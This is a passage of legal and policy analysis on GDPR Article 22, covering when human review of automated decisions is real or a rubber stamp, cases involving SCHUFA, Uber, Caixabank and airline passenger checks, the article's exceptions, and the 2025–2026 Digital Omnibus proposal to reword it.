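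Mike asks whether the program has judged someone, which is a move back towards the French Act of 1978 and the complaint that a machine should not pass judgment on people. But Mike's reason for asking is that such judgments last and limit what a person can do later, which would be equally true if a manager made them.

### Where the decision lies in a process with several stages

Organisations often combine programs and people in a sequence, which can make it unclear which step is the decision. Binns and Veale examined this problem in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). According to Mike's summary, they argued that it is also uncertain whether to measure a decision's significance by each outcome or by the effect of the whole process. They warned that focusing on the last step can hide earlier automated steps that have already determined the result.

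Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for one job. A filter rejects the 600 applicants who have less than three years' experience. A second program ranks the other 400 by how well their CVs match the job. A recruiter reads the 40 highest-ranked CVs, interviews ten people and hires one of them.

If the only decision is the final choice, Article 22 does not apply because a human made it. Nor does it apply if the whole process counts as one decision, because the recruiter took part. Yet no human looked at 960 of the applications. Under either reading, a company could automate almost the entire process and avoid Article 22 by adding an interview at the end. The CJEU rejected a similar result when it refused to treat SCHUFA's score as mere preparation.

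A better question is which step ended each applicant's chances and whether a human took part in it. For someone with two years' experience, that step was the filter, and no human took part. Recital 71 gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. The filter's simplicity is no defence. In 2019, Finland's data protection authority applied the article to the lender Svea Ekonomi, which had automatically excluded credit applicants because of their age. If many employers use the same filter, each applicant's loss becomes substantial, even though the employer could argue that she lost very little by missing a one in a thousand chance of this job. Mike argues that filters which keep whole categories of applicants from reaching a human reviewer significantly affect their prospects.

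The applicant ranked 300th is a harder case, because no program formally rejected her. The recruiter was free to read her CV but stopped at number 40. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the ranking would be a decision if the recruiter drew strongly on it, as a recruiter who never reads past the fortieth CV surely does. If the company bought the ranking from another firm, the parallel with SCHUFA is close. If it ran the program itself, the answer depends on the question about single organisations that the CJEU left open. It is also unclear how Mike's distinction applies. A ranking made for one vacancy looks like a missed opportunity, but a score that a recruitment platform stores and shows to other employers changes the applicant's standing.

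A candidate the recruiter interviewed and rejected has no such claim if the recruiter formed her own view. So the same program may have made a solely automated decision about the applicant ranked 300th but not about the candidate ranked fifth. The difference reflects what happened to each of them, but it is awkward for the company, which must know in advance what to tell applicants.

This approach partly matches the moral aversion to machine decisions, since it protects people whose applications no human considered. But it also covers a filter that only compares a number with a threshold, without assessing anyone's character or abilities. Someone who objects to machines judging people might not mind such a filter, but Article 22 can still apply to it because the rejected applicant has lost her chance of the job.

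## When human involvement is real and when it is a rubber stamp

Article 22 covers a rejection if the recruiter routinely signs off a program's ranking, but not if she forms her own view of the candidate. The GDPR does not set out how to tell the two apart, and the CJEU avoided the question when it ruled on SCHUFA's scores. Regulators have therefore developed most of the test, and they and national courts have applied it to teachers, bank staff, employment counsellors and the people who review Uber drivers' accounts.

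### The regulators' test

The test comes from guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party last revised in February 2018 and that its successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the central passage, under which a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee routinely apply computer-generated profiles without influencing the result. The involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A decision is not solely automated if a human reviews what is in effect a program's recommendation and weighs other factors before deciding.

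The AEPD then explains what each requirement means in practice. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation draft, goes into more detail. Despite its title, it is mainly about people who take part before a decision, not about the review that a person can demand afterwards. The Dutch regulator published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

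Authority means that the reviewer's job includes the power to change the outcome. In the AEPD's example, a prisoner applies for parole, and his file contains a computer's prediction that he will reoffend. A prison officer handles the case but can't change the prediction or the judge's decision, so the officer's involvement does not count.

An employee may also have the power to overrule a system but be afraid to use it. When Poland's public employment service introduced a program for profiling jobseekers, it told staff in a handbook that the system would record every change they made. According to research that the Dutch regulator cites, a trainer warned them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overruled the program. The AEPD tells controllers to look for pressure on reviewers, such as a cap on how many results they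 may dispute or an employer's reluctance to question a system it has paid for.

A competent reviewer needs to understand both the subject and the program. A health professional who reviews an automated diagnosis needs to know the relevant specialty. The Dutch regulator adds that reviewers should understand roughly how the program reaches its results and how often it is wrong. It concedes that assessing a program's output can be harder than making the decision without it, and suggests that a team may have to share the work when no one person has both kinds of knowledge.

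The reviewer also needs to see the data behind the program's output and be able to add to them, if necessary by contacting the person. Otherwise she cannot spot errors or missing context. The Dutch draft describes a warehouse worker whom a program flags as an underperformer for clocking in late, when he had been at the dentist. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary payment look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. The regulator warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to judge which facts are relevant.

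Finally, the person must actually consider the case, which takes time. The AEPD gives the example of an employee who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day. She would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute, so her review could not be real however senior or well trained she was. The Dutch regulator does not set a minimum time, because a suitable one depends on the stakes and complexity of the case.

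The review must also come before the decision affects anyone. If a program stops a passenger from boarding a flight, a reviewer who reads the file the next morning is too late to take part in the decision. But a program may select people for closer examination if nothing happens to them until a human has examined the case. In a letter to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the government reported the regulator's conclusion that such selections need no specific law if any consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement.

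Accuracy alone would justify most of these requirements, since a competent reviewer with time and information catches more mistakes. The Dutch regulator also asks which human qualities an algorithm lacks. It lists suggestions from the academic literature, including empathy, conscience and moral ability, and says that human discretion may protect human dignity. This is close to moral aversion to machine decisions. But the regulator admits that the question has no clear answer and warns that people have biases too, which may sometimes be a reason to use an algorithm instead.

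For people with a moral aversion to solely automated decisions, the test for real human involvement ensures that a person could have decided differently. It does not require that person to reach a conclusion before seeing the machine's, or to disagree with the machine at any particular rate.

### Professors, bank staff and moderators

In May 2021 Portugal's data protection authority examined a university's plan to supervise exams with software. As Mike describes the case, the software would analyse students' biometric patterns through their webcams and score each student's likelihood of cheating. Professors would then decide whether to investigate. The university argued that Article 22 did not apply because the professors would make the final decision.

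The authority rejected this argument. The professors had the power to decide, and nobody doubted that they knew their subjects, but the university had given them no guidelines for interpreting the scores and no criteria for deciding when to follow them. The authority thought this could lead them to confirm the system's results routinely. A professor who sees that a student scored 80% but doesn't know what produced the figure has little basis for disagreeing with it.

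The authority was assessing a proposed system, so it had to predict how professors would behave, and some might have ignored the scores altogether. Still, the decision shows that a regulator can find human involvement inadequate from the design of a process, without evidence that reviewers approve everything.

The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) reached the opposite result in two cases. In one, from January 2021, it considered how Caixabank profiled its customers. The bank's employees used the profiles when deciding on credit and prices, and the AEPD found that they exercised independent judgment in each case, so the decisions were not solely automated. It still fined Caixabank six million euros because the bank had not told customers enough about the profiles and had relied on invalid consent. Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 but does not exempt the company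 from the rest of the GDPR.

The second case, in 2022, concerned the dating app Grindr, which used automated signals to find content that might break its rules. Employees analysed the signals before deciding whether to remove content or block an account, and the AEPD found no breach of Article 22.

Mike doubts that this reasoning is still sufficient and thinks a regulator must now ask whether the employees had a genuine opportunity to reach a different conclusion, which is unlikely if a service has to moderate millions of items a day. The Dutch regulator cites research on a large social network where poorly paid moderators typically had only a few seconds for each item. Neither point proves that Grindr's staff worked this way, but both show that an employee can look at an item first without the review meeting most of what the Working Party's test requires.

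Caixabank has a stronger argument than Grindr that its human involvement was real, because its employees used the profile as one input to a further judgment about credit or price. Grindr's moderators had to decide whether to confirm what a program had already flagged. The closer a reviewer's task is to approving or rejecting an automated recommendation, the more it matters what else she knows and how much time she has.

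### People who design the system or advise within it

A company may point to its staff's earlier involvement in choosing the rules. Italy's data protection authority dealt with such a case in 2021, when it fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, 2.6 million euros. A program scored couriers and gave those with higher scores earlier access to shifts. Foodinho's staff had set the program's parameters, but this did not amount to involvement in decisions about individual couriers.

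Setting a system's parameters cannot count as human involvement in its decisions, any more than writing the program can, because Article 22 would then cover almost nothing. An employee who decides that missed shifts should lower a courier's score has not decided what to do about a particular courier who missed a shift because her bicycle was stolen, and may never learn of the theft.

For the same reason, supervising a system as a whole does not make its individual decisions human. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which regulates the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as monitoring a system's operation, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. An operator could do all this by watching error rates and stopping the program when they rise. That may protect thousands of people from a faulty system, but it does not mean that anyone has considered a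 particular application the program rejected.

The Austrian program for sorting jobseekers is a harder case, because each jobseeker had a counsellor who could depart from its result. In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the data protection authority's finding against the program.

In December 2023, two weeks after the CJEU's ruling on SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. Whether the system made automated decisions depended on how far its results determined what counsellors did, and their formal permission to disagree did not settle the question. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites the case for the requirement that controllers train and instruct their staff not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

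The Austrian and Portuguese cases therefore both depend on whether the organisation gives the counsellor or professor reasons and methods for disagreeing, as well as the right to do so. Training can supply these, but a documented course is weak evidence of real involvement if counsellors then have only a few minutes per jobseeker.

### Individual review of airline passengers

In *Ligue des droits humains*, decided in June 2022, the CJEU said more about the quality of human review than it did in its later SCHUFA judgment. The case concerned the EU's directive on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines must send to national police units. Computers compare the data with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The directive requires a person to review every match individually before the unit passes it on, and it forbids the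 authorities from basing a decision that harms a passenger on automated processing alone.

A Belgian human rights organisation argued that the system violated the rights to privacy and data protection. The CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly, and it relied on the human review as one of the safeguards. According to European Commission figures, reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of every six people the automated checks had flagged were false matches.

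The Court held that member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules. These must include objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates. The unit must document the review so that others can check whether it was lawful. When the reviewer's result differs from the automated one, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's.

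The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention, partly because they could make the individual review pointless. An officer who cannot find out why a program picked a passenger can only check whether the passenger looks suspicious to her.

The judgment interprets a different law, so it does not define "solely" in Article 22. The directive required human review in every case, whereas Article 22 lets a company either involve a human or rely on an exception. But the Portuguese authority had objected to the same defect a year earlier, when it found that professors had no criteria for interpreting a score. Both decisions treat guidance as strengthening human judgment. Too much guidance could weaken it, since a reviewer who must follow a checklist exactly may have no more discretion than the program.

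### Uber's drivers before the Amsterdam court

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim that people had really taken part in its decisions to dismiss drivers. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court found that the human reviews were only a symbolic act. It also held that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

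Mike compares the ruling with Caixabank's case. The bank's employees had demonstrably contributed to each decision, while Uber had not shown that its reviewers did the same for the dismissed drivers. A company has to support the factual claim that its staff review every case, and the comparison suggests this is why the claim succeeded in Spain and failed in Amsterdam.

In October 2023 the court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April decision and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of non-compliance. This ruling concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom.

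The court's April judgments on Uber and its competitor Ola covered more than dismissals. According to Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, the processes it classed as automated decisions included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating a "fraud probability score". The District Court had taken a much narrower view in 2021, when it found that the allocation of rides did not affect drivers significantly enough.

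### The 824.99 million euro fine

The largest case about Article 22 so far also concerns Uber, but the central complaint is that no human took part at all. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch regulator led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The regulator fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in a decision dated 17 August 2026, which it published four days later.

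The Dutch regulator's decision against Uber covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if it suspected fraud or if their ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers with deactivated accounts could not earn anything through Uber. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

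Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software treated certain behaviour as possible fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour to inflate a fare or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it. A human reviewer might have been useful here, because a driver who takes a detour may be trying to overcharge or may be avoiding a closed road.

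Uber disputes much of this. It told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate these accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also pointed out that drivers could dispute a suspension, but human intervention after a decision does not show that a human made the original one.

The number of drivers affected is unknown. The complaint involved 171 French drivers, but others may have lost access to their accounts without complaining. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 because of low ratings, but that figure covers only one of the years involved and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. PPC Land reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) that the Dutch regulator has not published a figure.

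Uber argues that the small number of drivers makes the fine disproportionate. The regulator calculated the fine from the company's turnover, which was about 44.5 billion euros in 2025. It is roughly 1.85% of turnover, and the GDPR allows up to 4%. The published summary does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the lack of information.

Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final decision. The Dutch regulator says the violations have stopped. In a statement quoted in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026), Uber called the policies "historic" and said it had discontinued them years ago.

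An important issue on appeal may be whether the temporary suspensions were serious enough. In 2021 the District Court thought that similar suspensions were not, because Uber could reverse them, but the regulators emphasise that drivers earn nothing while suspended. The parties disagree about whether anyone looked at the permanent deactivation cases. If Uber can show that someone did, the next question will be whether the review was more than the symbolic act that the Court of Appeal found in 2023.

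The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a computer should not make decisions with major consequences on its own, and that a human should have looked at the deactivations first. Verdier did not claim that the deactivations were mistaken, and the remark is among the closest to moral aversion of any official statement about Article 22. But Verdier also stressed that the drivers had suddenly lost their income, which a person could object to even if a manager had made the decision. A remark to the press is also weaker evidence of what the law protects than the reasoning in a judgment.

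### What an overturn rate can show

Companies and regulators often start by counting how often reviewers reject the machine's result. This count is easy to make but hard to interpret.

Suppose a platform's program flags 600 accounts for closure every day. Three reviewers split the cases evenly, so each must confirm or reject 200 closures in an eight-hour shift. That allows 2.4 minutes per case, even if nobody takes a break. On a typical day, the reviewers reject 12 of the 600 closures, or 2%.

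The rate at which a reviewer rejects a program's decisions cannot by itself show whether her review is real. Suppose the program flags 600 cases a day and is right in 98% of them. A perfect reviewer would reject only the 12 mistakes, or 2% of the cases, which could look like a rubber stamp. Somebody who rejected 12 cases at random to make the figures look respectable would have the same rate.

| What the reviewers do | Closures rejected | Mistakes corrected | Correct closures rejected | Mistakes left |
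|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find every mistake | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Reject 12 at random | 12 | about 0 | about 12 | about 12 |
| Find every mistake but are too suspicious | 60 | 12 | 48 | 0 |

The last row shows that a high overturn rate does not prove good review either. These reviewers reject 10% of the closures, so they do not defer to the program, but four out of five of their corrections are wrong. Their involvement might still be real under Article 22, because the test is whether a person considered the case, not whether she judged it correctly.

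The meaning of a rejection rate depends on how accurate the program is. A rate of 2% is consistent with perfect review of a good program. Among airline passengers, however, at least five out of six matches were false. If the program in the example were that bad, at least 500 of its 600 closures would be mistakes. Reviewers who rejected only 12 would be letting almost all of those mistakes through, which would be strong evidence of rubber-stamp review.

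The platform must therefore measure the program's accuracy against a sample of cases that other people have decided independently and with more time. A 98% agreement rate between reviewers and the program does not show that the program is right 98% of the time, because reviewers who approved everything would make any program look perfect.

The 2.4-minute average is ambiguous for a similar reason, because it doesn't show how the reviewers divide their time. If 540 of the cases are simple and take one minute each, the reviewers have 900 minutes left for the other 60, or 15 minutes per case. That could be enough to read a driver's explanation and look at the route of a disputed trip. If all 600 cases require reading a long correspondence, 2.4 minutes is too short, however much authority or training the reviewers have.

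Even so, the figures are useful as a warning. The Dutch regulator treats the overturn rate as a starting point for further investigation. A rate of exactly zero over several months would be hard to explain unless the program almost never made mistakes. It would also be hard to explain why a reviewer spent four seconds on every case, whatever its length.

### What a controller can offer as evidence

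The most direct test is whether reviewers notice when the machine's result is wrong in cases planted for them. The Dutch regulator compares this to mystery shopping. If the platform mixed 20 invented cases with clear mistakes into a month's work, attentive reviewers should find most of them. Someone who rejected 2% of closures at random would, on average, reject fewer than one of the 20. The invented mistakes must resemble real ones, because a reviewer who notices that a driver's listed age is impossible may still miss a false accusation of fraud.

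Controllers can also ask reviewers to decide some cases before they see the program's result. If the platform's reviewers disagreed with the program in 10% of these cases but rejected only 2% of closures in their ordinary work, the difference would suggest that seeing the result influences them. It would not show which judgment was better, since a reviewer working without the program may overlook something that the program found.

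EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends both methods and more ordinary records. An institution should set a maximum workload for each shift, log every rejected result, and have auditors examine a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%. The sample should include different outcomes, because a log of rejections leaves out the cases that reviewers approved without reading. For decisions with legal or other serious effects, more than one person should review the case independently, and the institution should record how often they disagree.

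The EDPS describes the checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance. It also warns against taking frequent corrections as a sign of success, because a system that needs constant human intervention to avoid harmful results is badly designed and the institution should not be using it. On this view, the passenger checks, in which five of six matches were false, had effective reviewers but a poor program.

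Collecting such evidence can discourage the independent judgment it is meant to measure. The Polish counsellors rarely corrected profiles, partly because a trainer had told them that the ministry would check. The Dutch regulator says that reviewers should be able to reject a result without fear of punishment for an honest mistake, though the controller can still check the quality of their work. If a log records only reviewers' disagreements with the machine, and they never have to justify agreeing with it, agreeing is the safer choice.

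Tests and averages also cannot prove what happened in one person's case. A driver who challenges her dismissal wants to know whether someone considered her account, and she can't learn that from the fact that reviewers found 18 of last month's 20 invented mistakes. The controller needs a record of her case that shows who reviewed it and when, what the reviewer could see besides the machine's result, and why the reviewer agreed with that result. Under the Working Party's guidelines, the controller should also record how far humans take part, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment (the written study of risks that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing).

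Mike, drawing on work by the legal scholar Sarra, places the burden of proof on the controller, which must show that a human "specifically and materially" intervened in the individual decision in a way that would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, the last condition is too strict, because a reviewer who studies a case carefully and agrees with the program's result alters nothing. A better requirement is that the reviewer would have changed the result if she had found good reason to. This fits the Working Party's focus on the power to change a decision.

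The GDPR supports placing the burden of proof on the controller. Article 5(2) requires controllers to be able to show that they follow the regulation's basic principles, including lawful processing. This is also practical, because the controller has the logs, the instructions and the reviewers, while the driver usually has only a message that her account is closed. She still has to show that a decision was made about her and that it seriously affected her. Once she has, a company that kept no record of the review may be unable to prove that it took place, even if someone did read her file.

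## When a machine may decide, and what the person can then demand

A controller may let a machine decide alone only under one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2). Companies usually rely on a contract or consent, and public bodies usually rely on a law.

### Contract, law and consent

The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines illustrate the contract exception with a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. The employer may find it practically impossible to identify suitable candidates unless a program first removes the irrelevant applications, so automated rejections may be necessary for it to sign a contract with the person it hires. If 20,000 people apply and a recruiter spends six minutes on each application, reading them all takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A lender with 60 applications a day would struggle to make the same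 argument, because at 15 minutes per application, two employees could decide them all each day.

Convenience does not make an automated decision "necessary" for a contract. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU interpreted the word "necessary" in a GDPR rule other than Article 22, one that lets companies process personal data when a contract requires it. The court held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable and less intrusive alternative. Regulators read Article 22's contract exception in much the same way.

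German income tax is an example of authorisation by law. Since 2017 the country's Fiscal Code has let tax offices assess taxes entirely by computer, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Writing something in a field of the tax return reserved for this purpose counts as such a reason, so a taxpayer with unusual circumstances can bring in a human before the decision. Anyone who disagrees with the assessment can still file an objection.

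Suppose a bank's app lets a customer who wants an overdraft choose between an immediate decision by a program and an employee's decision within two days. If the bank explains what the program does and she expressly agrees to it, the bank can rely on her consent. Consent must be free, so the consent exception would probably fail if the bank charged a fee for the employee's decision or took two months over it. Employers can rarely use this exception, because few job applicants feel able to refuse. The customer may withdraw her consent at any time, but this does not undo a refusal that the program has already issued.

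Under strict readings, these exceptions are hard for companies to use. A program that decides on overdrafts is not necessary for the contract if the bank has employees who can decide instead. Without such employees, customers can avoid the program only by giving up the overdraft, so their consent is hardly free. A bank that wants no human decision-makers must show that the number of requests makes human decisions impractical, or find a law that authorises the program.

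### What the person can demand afterwards

Suppose the customer chose the program and it refused her. She can demand human intervention. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the same authority and information as someone who takes part before a decision, and must also consider anything the customer adds. Her right to express her point of view lets her explain, for example, that she missed two payments last spring because she was in hospital, which the program had no way of recording. Her right to contest the decision obliges the bank to reconsider the refusal in light of what she has said.

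These rights have practical limits. The bank normally has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime, so if a program closes a driver's account, she may earn nothing while she waits. A reviewer may also study the case and refuse again. But a reviewer who confirms the refusal without reading the file puts the bank in breach of Article 22(3), even if an exception allowed the bank to automate the original decision.

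It is hard to contest a decision without knowing how the machine reached it. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation, but Article 22 does not, and a recital cannot create a right by itself. In February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the CJEU found a firmer basis for this right in the GDPR's right of access to one's own data. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated CK's finances as too weak. An Austrian court held that the agency owed CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, but the Vienna city administration, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the agency had already provided enough.

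The CJEU held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step of the calculation would satisfy this requirement. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. An agency might say, for example, that it used an applicant's income, debts and two late payments, and that she would have passed without the late payments. She could then check whether the payments were really late, but not whether the agency is right to give late payments so much weight, because that would require knowing how well they predict other people's behaviour.

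Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company that does so must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. It also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when disclosure would endanger a trade secret. A credit agency can therefore no longer decide for itself what to withhold, as SCHUFA did when it refused to tell OQ the factors behind her score.

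The CJEU tied the explanation to the person's rights to express a view and to contest the decision, so its purpose is to make those rights usable. The explanation addresses the complaint about secrecy and helps with the complaint about error. It does not address the objection of someone who understands the decision but still thinks a person should have made it.

### Public bodies in France and Italy

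In 2018 French lawmakers relaxed a forty-year-old ban on solely automated administrative decisions. A group of senators challenged the new law before the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French legislation. They argued that the administration would be handing its rule-making power to algorithms, some of which could change their own rules. The Council upheld the law on 12 June 2018 because it only let officials apply rules and criteria that they had set in advance.

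The Council relied on several safeguards. The administration must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain its main features. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not base the decision on the algorithm alone. The algorithm may not process sensitive data. Anyone can appeal to the administration, which must then decide without relying solely on the algorithm. Officials must control the system well enough to explain in detail how it handled a particular case. The Council concluded that an algorithm that revises its own rules without the controller's approval cannot be the sole basis of an administrative decision.

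French law therefore lets a machine make the first decision, but a human must decide any appeal. The Council wanted to ensure that officials make the rules and can explain how a system has applied them. A simple program that calculates a benefit from published criteria meets these conditions, and no human has to look at the result unless someone objects. The Council did not reason from a moral aversion to machine decisions, though someone with that aversion might welcome the appeal.

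The Italian cases arose from a large recruitment of teachers under a 2015 school reform. The education ministry used an algorithm to assign posts, and some teachers were sent to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues received the posts they had wanted. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in favour of a group of teachers because they could not find out how the algorithm had assigned the posts.

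The court thought a computer was well suited to sorting many standardised applications by fixed rules, and that removing officials could make the result more impartial by excluding their negligence or bad faith. But an algorithm that applies legal rules must be as open to scrutiny as the rules themselves. The administration must be able to explain in ordinary language what the algorithm does, and judges must be able to review it fully.

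In three further judgments that December, the Council of State required more human involvement. Citing Article 22, it held that someone in the process must be able to check, confirm or refute the automated decision. It also required that the algorithm be understandable and not discriminate. Companies that supply software to public bodies cannot rely on trade secrecy to avoid transparency, because they accept the need for it when they sell to the state. The court wanted a public authority to remain answerable for each decision, which is one of the moral reasons people give for wanting a human to decide. In its April judgment, however, the same court had seen a human's absence as an advantage.

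### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two changes to Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus. Under the first, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces this wording. The second change would let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

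EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* objects that the first change turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two are logically close, since a rule that allows a decision "only where" an exception applies still forbids it everywhere else. The new wording also no longer mentions a right, which would remove the best textual argument for the reading the CJEU rejected, that people must object before the rule protects them. EDRi's objection is stronger as a point about interpretation, because courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read conditions for a permission more generously.

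The change to the contract exception matters more. EDRi argues that it would make the test circular, because a company could build its service around a program and then call the program necessary to the service. A bank could dismiss its loan officers and cite their absence as the reason for automating. A regulator can currently answer that the bank could have kept them, but that answer would be irrelevant under the proposed test.

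The proposal would also limit the search for less intrusive methods to automated ones, leaving out decisions made by humans. According to the Commission's recital, a controller that can choose between several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive.

EDRi also fears that human intervention would become a formality, even though the proposal does not change the paragraph that guarantees it. If far more decisions become automated, more people will ask for a review, and a company that has dismissed its loan officers may have few people left who can conduct one properly.

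The European Data Protection Board endorsed the guidelines that require a controller to consider less intrusive methods, and the proposal would override that requirement. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. The Presidency of the Council of the EU, the member state that chairs its meetings, revisited this opinion before drafting its second compromise text in April.

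Supporters of the change want legal certainty. A human could in theory make almost any decision about a contract, so under a strict test the contract exception might almost never apply, and companies cannot easily predict when a regulator will accept that human review is impractical. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the new wording on necessity the Commission's "most useful clarification" of Article 22. More broadly, Barczentewicz argues that data protection authorities interpret the GDPR too expansively and that lawmakers should settle such questions. The United Kingdom, which inherited Article 22 from EU law, has already relaxed it.

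According to the Council of the EU, the European Commission said the package was not meant to weaken protection. That is hard to reconcile with the change to the contract exception. If the CJEU applied its reasoning in the Meta case to Article 22, the new wording would permit decisions that the current article forbids. There may be good economic reasons to permit them, but the change would be more than a clarification.

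### What the Council changed and where the proposal stands

A month after the Council of the EU's first compromise text, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the proposal to weaken Article 22 was "no longer present", which was only partly true of the texts that followed. In its April note, the Council explained that it had kept the article's prohibition and rights-based form because several member states had asked for this. But it put the change on necessity in recital 38, where it remained in the June 2026 draft.

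| Text | Form of the rule | Can a decision be "necessary" for a contract if a human could make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current Article 22 | Right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions | Rarely, according to regulators |
| European Commission, November 2025 | Decision allowed only under an exception | Yes, in the article itself |
| Council drafts, April to June 2026 | Right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions | Yes, but only in recital 38 |

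Moving the change to a recital weakens it, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "necessary" is unclear enough for a bank to cite recital 38 in its defence. But a recital cannot override an article, so a court could still hold that a decision is not necessary if a loan officer could easily make it. Barczentewicz dislikes the compromise for this reason, and because it gives data protection authorities so much influence over what counts as necessary.

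Barczentewicz also objects that the Council of the EU would make the European Data Protection Board responsible for specifying the criteria for decisions based on profiling. The Board already has this task under Article 70 of the GDPR. The Council's June draft only changes which paragraph of Article 22 the task refers to.

The member states' ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October 2026 without adopting it and agreed on a revised version two weeks later. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the late changes as stronger protection for trade secrets and a report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. Neither change concerns automated decisions. Some businesses had wanted much more from the package as a whole, and the Swedish business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar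 från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was backing away from simplifying the GDPR.

In the European Parliament, the committees on industry and on civil liberties share responsibility for the proposal. Rijo reported in late October that members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments and that the Parliament had not yet adopted a position. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, which left about two months for a vote, negotiations and final approval. As of December 2026, the current Article 22 still applies.

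Neither side in this debate relies much on moral aversion to machine decisions. EDRi comes closest when it describes Article 22 as a limit on automation "as a mode of governance". But it also says lawmakers treated these decisions as "inherently high-risk", and better programs and safeguards could reduce that risk.

### Whether acceptance can remove the wrong

The exceptions are a problem for the claim that Article 22 forbids what moral aversion condemns. If it is wrong in itself for a machine to refuse someone a loan, it is unclear why her consent or a contract should make it acceptable. The law treats some acts as wrong even when the person affected consents. In 1995 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, allowed a mayor to ban a show in which spectators threw a man with dwarfism. The man took part willingly and earned his living from it, but the court held that the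 show violated human dignity. If European lawmakers had thought machine decisions were wrong in this way, they would not have let people consent to them.

The best reply is that the wrong may lie in imposing a machine's decision on someone who has not accepted it. Many acts are wrong only without consent, and a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her even if the operation succeeds. On this view, the overdraft customer who presses the button for an instant answer has no complaint, but a customer whose bank never offered her an employee instead does. The program's accuracy doesn't change either case, so the objection is still moral rather than a worry about error.

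This reply explains the consent exception well. It covers the requirement that consent be explicit and free, and the role of explicit consent in the stricter rule on sensitive data.

The contract exception is harder to explain in this way. A loan applicant has accepted that the bank will decide, but not that a machine will. If only her agreement to the machine mattered, the bank could ask for it, and the GDPR would not need a separate exception for contracts. Her choice of bank could count as agreement if she knew which other banks still had loan officers decide, but it would mean little if every bank used a program.

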